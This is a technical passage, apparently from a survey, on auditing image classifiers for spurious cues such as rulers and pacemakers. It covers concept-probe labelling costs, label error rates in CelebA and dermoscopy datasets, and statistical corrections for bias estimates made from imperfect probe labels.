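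The probes need about 83 hours of human work, or 1.5% of the time full labelling takes. The 1,000 examples per concept match the number in SwordBench, which has 500 positive and 500 negative images for each concept.

That total leaves out the search for examples. If a cue appears in 1% of the images, a person viewing them in random order has to look at about 50,000 to find 500 examples. At five seconds each, that takes 69 hours for one cue. If all 40 cues were that rare and the annotator searched for each separately, the search would take about 2,800 hours, half the time needed to label everything.

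In general, finding *n* examples of a cue with prevalence *p* means viewing about *n*/*p* images, however large the collection is. A probe therefore saves most when the collection is much larger than *n*/*p*. The counts that Wegley and colleagues published for the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019 show how much this varies between artifacts:

| Artifact | Images that show it | Share | Images to view for 500 examples | Hours at 5 seconds each |
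|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 9,187 | 36% | 1,400 | 2 |
| Ruler | 3,445 | 14% | 3,700 | 5 |
| Ink marks | 621 | 2.5% | 20,400 | 28 |

Labelling the whole collection for one artifact would take 35 hours at the same speed. An auditor who wants 500 random examples of ink marks would do four-fifths of that work before fitting a probe, so they might as well label the remaining images by hand.

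Rare cues also make the final check less reliable. At 1% prevalence, 500 random images contain about five that show the cue. If the probe flags four of the five, its recall on the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. For such cues, the auditor needs to check more images or sample flagged and unflagged images separately.

### Using the probe to find its own examples

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues reduce the cost of the search by fitting a rough probe early and letting it decide which images people look at next:

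1. Start with a few images that are known to show the cue, and label the rest "absent".
2. Fit a CAV to these labels.
3. Rank the images labelled "absent" by their projection onto the CAV.
4. Have people inspect the top of the list and correct the labels.
5. Refit the CAV and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Even a mediocre ranking greatly reduces the number of images an annotator must inspect. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images show the cue, and a probe has an AUC of 0.88, with scores for images with and without the cue following normal distributions with equal variance. At a threshold that 1% of the images without the cue pass, about 26% of the images with the cue would pass. An annotator would inspect 1,250 images to find 260 examples, compared with about 26,000 images in a random search.

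People review only high-scoring images labeled "absent", so wrong "present" labels stay in the data, and nobody checks low-scoring images. If the first known rulers are all black, transparent ones might rank low in every round, and the labels could stop changing while images with transparent rulers are still labeled "absent". Inspecting a random sample of low-scoring images would guard against this.

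#### How well the rankings work

Pahde and colleagues tested the rankings on three image collections: ISIC 2019, a subset of 28,878 CheXpert X-rays with pacemaker labels, and HyperKvasir, which has 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract. Some artifacts, such as rulers, band-aids and pacemakers, were already in the images. The researchers inserted others so they would know exactly which images had them. They added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanoma images and a timestamp to 10% of the HyperKvasir images that show disease, and they brightened 10% of the X-rays that show an enlarged heart.

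They trained a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on each collection and fitted SVM directions at several layers. For comparison, they also ranked images by the single neuron that did best on validation images.

Besides AUC, they report *average precision*, which is the mean of the precision values at each image in the ranked list that shows the cue. If the only two ruler images are in first and fourth place, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Average precision is a better guide than AUC to an annotator's workload because it depends heavily on the top of the list. Each cell below gives the AUC and then the average precision on test images.

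| Layer | Ruler, CAV | Ruler, neuron | Timestamp, CAV | Timestamp, neuron | Pacemaker, CAV | Pacemaker, neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.08 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.89 / 0.63 | 0.91 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.25 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.52 |
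| VGG16, layer 13 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.43 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.41 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.26 | 0.80 / 0.13 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.22 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.20 |
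| ResNet50, block 4 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| ViT, last layer | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.15 |

The other artifacts were easier or about as easy. Every CAV had an average precision of at least 0.96 for band-aids and brightness, and between 0.83 and 0.92 for the black circle.

The choice of layer matters most for pacemakers. The probe's ranking of images is nearly useless to an annotator at layer 4 of VGG16 but very good at layer 10. AUC alone can be misleading. The timestamp probe at layer 13 has an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43, so many images without a timestamp rank near the top.

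CAVs usually beat single neurons, often by a wide margin, but one neuron in the last block of ResNet50 ranks pacemakers better than any of the CAVs. An auditor with validation labels can try both, since ranking by a neuron takes no extra work.

These AUCs are higher than the 0.91 that the best SwordBench method reached on ISIC, but SwordBench reversed the correlation between artifact and diagnosis in its test set, whereas Pahde and colleagues split each collection randomly into 80, 10 and 10%. If a direction partly tracked an enlarged heart, that would therefore still raise its AUC for pacemakers. They also measured how well the directions rank images but did not measure how many hours annotators save.

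#### Images that the existing labels missed

Some of the apparent errors in these rankings are errors in the labels. Pahde and colleagues found rulers in high-scoring images (around the 99th percentile) that had no ruler label. They found unlabelled pacemakers and a barely visible ink mark in the same way. The paper shows examples but doesn't say how many labels were wrong. Each unlabelled ruler near the top of the list lowers the measured average precision, so the true figures for rulers and pacemakers may be somewhat better than those in the table.

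### Finding the cue within the image

A probe gives the whole image one score, but an auditor may want to know which pixels produced it. The score is a sum of products, one for each neuron. Pahde and colleagues trace these products back to the pixels with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which divides each neuron's contribution among the neurons feeding into it, in proportion to how much each supplied. This produces a heatmap, which a brightness threshold turns into an outline of the cue.

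The researchers knew where they had inserted the artifacts, so they could check the computed outlines against the true ones. They used *intersection over union*, the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. For the timestamp, the score ranged from 0.26 to 0.68 depending on the layer. For the black circle, it never exceeded 0.16, because the models responded to the edge of the circle and not to the dark area around it.

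Even a poor outline of an artifact can help correct a biased model, for example by retraining the model with a penalty for using pixels inside the outline. The original VGG16 model classified only 25% of lesion images correctly when every image had the black circle. Retraining raised this to 73% with either the true outlines or the computed ones, even though the computed outlines matched the true ones poorly. The edge was apparently the part of the circle that affected the model's predictions. For ResNet50, the computed outlines raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, while the true ones raised it to 51%.

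Other limits are harder to avoid. The best layer for outlining a cue may not be the best layer for detecting it. Some cues, such as a change in brightness, have no location to outline. For the transformer, the researchers could not reliably trace scores back to pixels, so they measured the effect of whole image regions, which gives coarser outlines. An auditor who needs precise outlines of every ruler will still have to draw or correct many of them by hand.

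### How often manual labels are wrong

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, tested CelebA's labels in three ways. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 images for all 40 attributes. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph, and counted how often CelebA gives the two copies different labels. For each of the 12 attributes on which annotators agreed best, two people checked at least 500 "true" and 500 "false" labels and settled disagreements by discussion.

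| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 images | Contradictions in 5,068 pairs | Wrong "true" labels | Wrong "false" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Wearing necklace | 49 | 316 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | – | – |
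| Smiling | 141 | 196 | – | – |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | – | – |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two error rates for the open mouth.)

The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes. They disagreed about half the time on pointy noses, oval faces and high cheekbones. They also disagreed on one image in ten about blond hair, a common class in bias studies.

Some of the "errors" reflect differences in what people saw or how they defined an attribute. The checkers saw cropped faces, while the original labellers may have seen the full photograph, which would explain many of the missing necklaces. People can also disagree about whether short stubble counts as a goatee. But the checkers agreed with each other on 98% of the images for goatees and baldness, so a clear definition was possible, and the published labels don't follow it.

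Errors like these limit the measured quality of any probe. About 2% of CelebA's test images have the label "bald". At that rate, 2,000 of 100,000 images would have the label, but only about 1,130 of those would show bald people, and another 400 bald people would lack the label. A probe that recognised baldness perfectly would therefore get an F1 score of only 0.64 against the published labels. Label errors may explain part of the low average F1 on CelebA in SwordBench.

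*MAAD-Face* reports that three evaluators looked at 50 positive and 50 negative CelebA images for each attribute and agreed with 85% of the labels. Most of the errors were among the positives. The 85% is an average over equal numbers of positives and negatives, so it can't be applied directly to the full collection, where most attributes appear in far fewer than half the images.

Correcting the labels takes a lot of manual work even with the help of classifiers. Wu and colleagues cleaned the labels for one attribute, open mouth, by training several classifiers on hand-checked images and accepting the classifiers' label where they agreed and a sample check found few errors. People still labelled 60,858 images, 30% of the collection, which would take about 85 hours at five seconds each.

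#### Dermoscopy artifacts

There is less evidence for artifacts in skin images. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) labelled 2,000 real and 4,000 computer-generated images for hair, frames, rulers and other artifacts. It measured agreement on a small subsample with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was above 0.7, with rulers highest and the mixed "other" category lowest. If two annotators each see rulers in 20% of the images, they would agree on 68% of images by chance, and a kappa of 0.7 means they agree on about 90%.

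*DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) labels 20,211 images for seven artifacts, a total of 141,477 labels. The team ran two separate sets of automatic detectors and had experts review the results. They counted an artifact as present if any part of it was visible, even a single thin hair or one tick mark of a ruler, whereas their automatic hair detectors needed hair to cover 3% of the image. Two teams could therefore label the same images carefully and still report very different numbers of images with hair, because they defined its presence differently.

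They also list what annotators tend to confuse. Dark straight hairs resemble ruler lines, and small cysts resemble bubbles in the gel. Ink can resemble a blue-white veil, a hazy colour within the lesion that dermatologists treat as a possible sign of melanoma. If annotators sometimes mistake the veil for ink, they will record ink beside malignant lesions more often than it occurs, and the auditor will find a spurious correlation caused by labelling errors.

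### Errors that a probe inherits, and errors that it exposes

A probe fitted to imperfect labels can be more accurate than the labels, if the errors are random. Suppose a share α of the images labelled "present" don't show the cue, and a share β of those labelled "absent" do. If the mislabelled images are otherwise typical of the group they really belong to, the difference of means becomes

[(1 − α)**μ**⁺ + α**μ**⁻] − [β**μ**⁺ + (1 − β)**μ**⁻] = (1 − α − β)(**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻)

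where **μ**⁺ and **μ**⁻ are the true means. The errors shorten the vector but don't turn it. With CelebA's error rates for "bald", the vector keeps 56% of its length and points the same way. The auditor would need more examples to estimate it equally well, and a threshold tuned on the same labels could still be wrong.

Real labeling errors are rarely random. The people whom CelebA wrongly labels "bald" probably include many with shaved heads or receding hairlines, and these would pull the probe's direction towards short or thin hair. If annotators mistake blue-white veils for ink, the probe will give veils a high score. It will then repeat this mistake throughout the collection, and comparing its output with more labels from the same annotators won't reveal the problem.

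A probe can expose an isolated mistake, where an image's label differs from those of similar images, as with the unlabelled rulers that Pahde and colleagues found. The search works best on images that the probe wasn't fitted to, because a classifier can reproduce wrong labels in the examples it was trained on. A person must then decide each case, since a high score on an unlabelled image may also mean that the probe is wrong.

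A probe can also leave difficult images to people. *MAAD-Face* took a similar approach when it transferred labels from CelebA and another collection to 3.3 million new face images. Its classifier left about 20% of the labels blank because its confidence was low. Evaluators agreed with 91% of the remaining labels, compared with 85% for CelebA, although the attributes and images differed.

Discarding doubtful faces leaves only those on which people happen to agree, which can make a concept seem more clear-cut than it is. The evaluators in *MAAD-Face* agreed with every "attractive" label they checked, but the two annotators in Wu and colleagues' study disagreed about attractiveness on 377 of 1,000 faces.

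### Attributes that cannot be settled by looking

Annotators can settle whether a photograph contains a ruler by looking more closely, but a person's gender and ethnicity depend on facts that looking can't settle, such as how the person identifies and who their ancestors were. CelebA's "male" label is among its most consistent, with contradictions in only 12 of 5,068 pairs. This shows that labellers read the same faces in the same way, but they could still be wrong about the person.

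Labels of perceived gender are the right ones if an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to a feminine appearance. To find out whether the model makes more errors for women, the auditor needs to know which people in the photographs are women, and the best source is usually what those people say about themselves. An auditor can use a probe fitted to perceived gender only for the first question, however accurate the probe is.

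Annotators disagree more when categories are vague. For *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled the apparent gender, ethnicity and age of faces in 1,200 computer-generated pictures. The faces didn't belong to real people, so there were no true answers. When choosing among four ethnicities, the annotators agreed on 96% of one set of firefighters but only 74% of a second set generated to be more diverse. When they sorted pictures of chief executives into young, middle-aged and elderly, they agreed on half of the pictures.

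### Labels from text and from vision-language models

Two newer labeling methods don't require collecting examples. One turns a written description into a concept direction, and the other uses a vision-language model to detect whether the cue is present. In the illustrative calculation, either would cut the human work from 83 hours to the 28 hours of checking.

#### Directions from text

In 2023, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, derived concept directions from text using CLIP. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so the phrase "a photo of a ruler" corresponds to a vector **t** that should lie near pictures of rulers. Other vision models have no such link to text. To provide one, the researchers passed the ImageNet training images through both CLIP and the other model, and trained a linear layer to predict CLIP's representation from the other model's. This step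 needs no labels. If the layer multiplies a representation **a** by a matrix *W* and adds an offset **b**, then

**t** · (*W***a** + **b**) = (*W*ᵀ**t**) · **a** + **t** · **b**

The last term is the same for every image, so *W*ᵀ**t** acts as a CAV in the original model. The researchers score images by cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the mapped representation and can change the ranking somewhat. Once the layer exists, adding a new concept only requires typing a phrase.

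On RIVAL10, a dataset of everyday photographs labeled for 28 attributes, the method had an AUC of 0.8 with a standard ResNet-50, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. That is good enough to produce the first few examples for Pahde and colleagues' procedure, but too weak to define the groups in an audit.

The results may not carry over to medical images. The linear layer learns from ImageNet photographs, which look very different from dermoscopy images, and how CLIP represents "gel bubble" depends on the captions it was trained on. The auditor also has less control over what the direction means. With example images, the auditor can balance the set so that rulers appear equally often beside benign and malignant lesions, but a direction built from a phrase includes whatever CLIP associates with that phrase.

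#### Labels from vision-language models

Kupssinskü and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same labelling task as their two annotators. The table shows how often each pair of labellers chose the same label. "Original" pictures come from an unmodified image generator, and "adjusted" ones from a version meant to produce more varied people.

| Pictures and attribute | GPT-4o and person 1 | GPT-4o and person 2 | The two people |
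|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, gender, original | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nurses, gender, adjusted | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| Firefighters, ethnicity, original | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Firefighters, ethnicity, adjusted | 63% | 59% | 74% |
| Executives, age, original | 24% | 67% | 50% |
| Executives, age, adjusted | 80% | 95% | 83% |

The researchers conclude that such models can be a viable substitute for human evaluators, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. People labelled 99.5% of the original nurses "female", so a program that always answered "female" would have matched their labels almost perfectly. The adjusted firefighters are a better test because their ethnicity varies more, and there GPT-4o's labels matched each person's clearly less often than people's labels matched each other's.

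The statistical test can't establish equivalence either. It compares how many images each annotator put in each category, so two annotators could pass while disagreeing about many individual images. A non-significant result also doesn't show that two annotators are the same. Even so, 5 of the 12 comparisons between GPT-4o and a person showed a significant difference.

Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that probing Llama-3.2-11B's patches was more accurate than asking the model directly. The probe learned from labelled examples, so the gap is partly due to those labels.

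Both models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may label visible objects, such as rulers and pacemakers, much more accurately. A better model would help less with apparent age, because the two people agreed on only half of the original executives and no answer could match both of them on the other half.

To test whether a model relies on a concept, an auditor still has to fit a CAV in that model, but a vision-language model can label the examples. Any systematic errors in those labels would carry over into the CAV, as they would with human labels.

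### When nobody has labelled the groups

Many methods for correcting a biased model need labels, so the cost of labeling affects correction as well as measurement. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods on image data with few examples and very strong spurious correlations, conditions they consider typical of medicine. Four of the five need group labels, including one that retrains the model to do well on the group where it performs worst and one that removes the CAV's direction from the representation.

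Studies of such methods usually assume that the labels exist. Delzer and Bender instead tested each of the four twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), a technique that groups images by how the model seems to have classified them. SpRAy begins with a heatmap for each image, made with LRP, that shows which pixels supported the prediction. It then computes the similarity of every pair of heatmaps **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ, for example as

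exp(−‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A clustering algorithm collects similar heatmaps, and a person looks at each cluster and gives all its images the same label. If half of the handwritten zeros in a training set are red, the heatmaps fall into two clear clusters, one for zeros that the model recognises by colour and one for those that it recognises by shape. A person can label thousands of images by judging two clusters.

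SpRAy was a poor substitute for manual labels in harder cases. Delzer and Bender report that it performed badly on complex features and when groups were severely imbalanced. Both problems arise because SpRAy clusters heatmaps of what the model used in each image. A rare group, such as malignant lesions with a band-aid, may have too few heatmaps to form its own cluster, and an image with a ruler that the model ignored may end up among the images without rulers. Pahde and colleagues found that heatmaps for images with real rulers were scattered across many clusters because the rulers appear in different places. These images came together only when the researchers clustered relevance scores from a deeper layer.

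Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the one method in Delzer and Bender's comparison that needs no group labels, worked most consistently. It adds copies of the training images, each altered just enough to change the model's decision, to break the link between cue and class.

But Delzer and Bender found that small groups made the choice of model and settings unreliable even when the labels were correct. Developers choose between versions of a corrected model by comparing their accuracy on validation images, and the rarest group may have only a handful. With ten such images, a single mistake changes the group's accuracy by ten percentage points.

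When an auditor already knows which cue to look for, a concept probe can help find the rare group, so one paper's claim that manual annotation is the only broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy is too pessimistic. For example, a probe for rulers can rank every malignant lesion by how likely it is to have no ruler, and a person can check the top of the list. This gives better labels for malignant lesions without rulers and may find more of them, but it can't help if the collection contains only ten.

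## How can bias be estimated from labels that contain errors?

An auditor can estimate an error gap by taking the classifier's error rate on images the probe flags as containing a cue and subtracting its error rate on the remaining images. If the probe makes mistakes, each group contains images that belong in the other, and the measured gap can be less than half the true gap or larger than it. The auditor can correct the estimate by manually labeling a few hundred randomly chosen images, but the corrected estimate has a wide margin of error when the cue is rare.

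### How probe mistakes change the gap

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 lesion photographs contain a ruler. The classifier misclassifies 30% of those and 10% of the rest, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. The probe flags 80% of the images with rulers (its recall, or *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of the images without rulers unflagged (its *specificity*).

| Probe label | With ruler | Without ruler | All images | Classifier errors | Error rate |
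|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 | 240 + 90 = 330 | 19.4% |
| Unflagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 | 60 + 810 = 870 | 10.5% |

The measured gap is 8.9 points. It is inaccurate mostly because only 47% of the images in the flagged group contain a ruler, and the other 53% lower the group's error rate towards 10%. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 11 points, so the auditor would be confident in a wrong answer. A larger collection would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

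Two properties of the probe determine how much the gap shrinks. *Positive predictive value* (PPV), another name for precision, is the share of flagged images that have the cue. *Negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of unflagged images that don't. Let *e*₁ be the classifier's error rate on images with the cue and *e*₀ its error rate on the rest. If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes once we know whether the cue is present, the rulers that the probe finds and the rulers that it misses have the same error rate, *e*₁. Each measured rate is then a weighted average:

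flagged error rate = PPV × *e*₁ + (1 − PPV) × *e*₀

unflagged error rate = (1 − NPV) × *e*₁ + NPV × *e*₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*e*₁ − *e*₀)

Here PPV is 800/1,700, or 0.471, and NPV is 8,100/8,300, or 0.976, so the factor is 0.446. Dividing the measured gap of 8.9 points by 0.446 recovers the true gap of 20. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) states the same relationship as a bound on the error. It shows that under this condition the measured gap is off by at most the true gap times [(1 − PPV) + (1 − NPV)], which is 11.1 points in the example.

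The factor depends heavily on how common the cue is. The same probe gives very different results in three collections with the same true gap of 20 points:

| Share of images with the cue | PPV | NPV | Factor | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 14.1 points |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 8.9 points |
| 1% | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.5 points |

An auditor who compares errors within each diagnosis needs a separate factor for each diagnosis. In SwordBench's ISIC training images, where rulers are much more common beside malignant lesions, this probe would shrink a gap among malignant lesions to 49% of its true size and a gap among benign lesions to 69%, so equal gaps would look unequal.

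The factor also depends on the type of mistake. In a set of 1,000 images, half with rulers, a probe might mislabel 200. If it misses 100 rulers and wrongly flags 100 other images, the factor is 0.60. If all 200 mistakes are missed rulers, PPV rises to 1 and the factor to 0.71. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, for a fixed number of mistakes, the best group predictor is sometimes the one whose mistakes fall most unevenly on the two groups.

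### When the probe and the classifier err on the same images

The rule holds if the probe's mistakes are random, or if the probe and the classifier use unrelated features. Neither condition is likely when the probe takes the classifier's own representation as input.

Suppose the classifier makes more errors on images with rulers because it treats rulers as a sign of malignancy. The probe will miss a transparent ruler that barely registers in the representation, but that ruler also has little effect on the classifier. A row of tick-like hairs that resembles a ruler in the representation can make both the probe and the classifier respond as if a ruler were present. The probe therefore sorts images by whether the representation registers a ruler, which is closer to the cause of the errors than whether the image contains one. This makes the measured gap in error rates larger than it would be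 with correct labels.

Blur, by contrast, shrinks the gap if the probe misses rulers in blurred photographs and the classifier also does badly on those photographs, because the hardest ruler images then end up in the unflagged group.

The table below shows both cases. In every row, the probe still has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the classifier errs on 30% of all ruler images and 10% of images without rulers. The rows differ only in how much the probe's and the classifier's mistakes overlap.

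| Case | Error rate, rulers found | Error rate, rulers missed | Error rate, false flags | Measured gap | Gap after dividing by 0.446 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 30% | 30% | 10% | 8.9 | 20.0 |
| Both respond to the same ruler signal | 35% | 10% | 30% | 24.5 | 54.9 |
| Both fail on blurred images | 22.5% | 60% | 10% | 4.7 | 10.5 |

In the second row, the correction turns a fairly small error into a very large one. An auditor could not detect this from the probe's accuracy, which is the same in all three rows.

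Researchers who study lending face the same problem, because US lenders are often not allowed to ask applicants their race and regulators have had to infer it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves all of them. The poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the lender rejects all of them. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An analyst who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood would measure a gap of 100 points, rather than the 16 predicted by the rule above, because the neighbourhood determines both the inferred group and the outcome.

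Chen and colleagues also tested this on about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded race. Inferring race from the applicant's census tract exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, by an amount that depended on the threshold. They propose counting each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. This method gives exactly 40 points in the two-neighbourhood example, but it understated the gaps in the mortgage data. It is unbiased only if people with the same estimated probability have the same average outcome regardless of their true group.

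A more accurate predictor of group membership doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of bias. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven classifiers to infer gender from census records and used each to estimate the gender gap in an income classifier's performance. The true gap was 11.5 points. The least accurate of the seven, at 82.7%, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points, while one with 83.8% accuracy gave 20.5. They also constructed a case in which using the best possible group predictor gives an estimated gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero.

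Label errors can even reverse a comparison between models. If the rule held, the same probe would shrink every model's gap by the same factor, so their order would not change. Zhu and colleagues inferred race from surnames in COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending. Random forests treated the groups more equally than decision trees when measured with the inferred labels, but less equally when measured with the true labels.

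### What an auditor can conclude without assuming independence

An auditor who assumes nothing about how the probe's mistakes overlap with the model's can still calculate the range of possible gaps. In the ruler example, the 800 flagged images with rulers could account for anywhere from none to all of the flagged group's 330 errors. The 200 unflagged images with rulers could account for anywhere from none to 200 of the other group's 870 errors. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from −13 to +46 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the model's error rate is higher or lower on images with rulers.

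Such bounds become useful when the group predictor is very accurate. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) trained a network to predict patients' sex from CheXpert X-rays with a 2.3% error rate. Without using the true sex labels, they could guarantee that a second network's rate of detecting abnormal X-rays differed between the sexes by no more than about 10 percentage points. Adjusting the second network's predictions to minimise the bound lowered it to 6 points. Concept probes for small or rare cues are usually less accurate than this sex predictor. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds that also use a small set of true group labels.

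### Labelling a random sample by hand

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the images and compute the gap from those labels alone. The probe's errors do not affect this estimate, so it is unbiased apart from any annotator mistakes, but it is imprecise. A random 500 of the 10,000 images would contain about 50 with rulers, and the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 13 points.

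Using the same sample only to estimate PPV and NPV, and then applying the rule, does not solve this problem. About 85 of the 500 images would be flagged, which would narrow PPV only to between roughly 36% and 58%. The corrected gap could then range from 16 to 26 points, before allowing for sampling error in the measured gap. The calculation would also still assume unrelated mistakes.

Using the probe's flags to choose which images to label is more efficient. If annotators label 250 random flagged images and 250 random unflagged ones, they find about 124 rulers instead of 50. The auditor must then weight the results, because each flagged image in the sample represents 6.8 images in the collection and each unflagged one represents 33.2. In the example with unrelated mistakes, this sampling method cuts the margin of error to about 10 points.

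### Fitting the probe on a separate backbone

An auditor who needs a probe only to sort images can fit it on a different *backbone*, the pretrained network that supplies the representation. This removes mistakes caused by the classifier's representation, such as confusing hairs with a ruler when no other model does. It does much less to prevent mistakes on blurred photographs, which are hard for any network.

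Image models tend to fail on the same images. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), a varied set of ResNet-18 networks all misclassified the same 14.3% of the images and all classified another 48.2% correctly. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that errors overlap as much between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them as within either group. Training data seems to matter more than design. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the errors of two copies of one network trained on different versions of ImageNet overlapped less than those of two different networks trained on the same version. These studies compare models doing the same task, whereas a ruler probe and a melanoma classifier do different tasks, so their errors may overlap less. Still, the results suggest choosing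 a backbone trained on different images over one that only has a different architecture.

Agreement between two backbones trained on the same labels is only weak evidence that a bias estimate is accurate, because both may have learned the same label errors. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) repeats its measurements with a convolutional network and a transformer, which performed similarly, but both learned the attributes from the same labelled images.

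### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small manually labelled sample with probe labels for everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the manual labels to measure the error in an estimate based on predictions, and then subtract it. Take the share of images that contain a ruler. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the probe flags image *x* and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be the manual label. With *n* labelled images *x*ᵢ and *N* unlabelled images *x̃*ⱼ, the estimate is

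(1/*N*) Σⱼ *f*(*x̃*ⱼ) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)

and its 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(σ²(*f* − *y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. In the ruler example, the probe flags 17% of the unlabelled images. In a typical labelled sample of 500, it flags 85 images while people find 50 rulers, so it overstates the share by 7 points. The estimate is 17% − 7% = 10%, which is correct.

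With large enough samples, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true value, however inaccurate the probe is. The basic version requires the labelled and unlabelled images to be random draws from the same population, and the probe to have been fitted on other data. It also treats the manual labels as correct, so any systematic errors the annotators make carry over into the result.

The guarantee doesn't cover the width of the interval. For this probe the margin is 2.9 points, compared with 2.6 points from the 500 manual labels alone, so using the predictions makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying every *f* in the formula by a weight that depends on the quality of the predictions. The best weight here is about 0.42, which reduces the margin to 2.2 points. A useless probe would get a weight near zero, leaving the ordinary estimate from manual labels.

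An error gap needs a different formula, because the probe predicts which group an image belongs to and not the outcome being averaged. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with an estimator that they call Predict-Then-Debias:

gap = probe-label gap on the unlabelled images + (manual-label gap − probe-label gap, both on the labelled sample)

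The method works even when the probe's mistakes are related to the classifier's. When both respond to the same ruler signal, the first term averages 24.5 points and the bracket averages 20 − 24.5, so the errors cancel and the estimate averages 20. To get a confidence interval, the auditor resamples the images at random with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this a couple of thousand times. The sample can deliberately include more flagged images, as long as the auditor weights them.

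Kluger and colleagues tested the method in seven experiments on housing, forest, protein and census data. The method's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time or slightly more, and were narrower than intervals from the labelled data alone. Treating predictions as true measurements sometimes put the estimate off by a third or more, and the error often did not shift the estimate towards zero.

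Adding probe labels to manual labels can improve an audit's estimate only modestly. In the ruler example with unrelated mistakes, adding them to 500 random manual labels reduces the margin of error on the gap from 13 points to about 10, the same reduction as about 340 extra manual labels would give. A more accurate probe would help more, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only about 50 confirmed ruler images.

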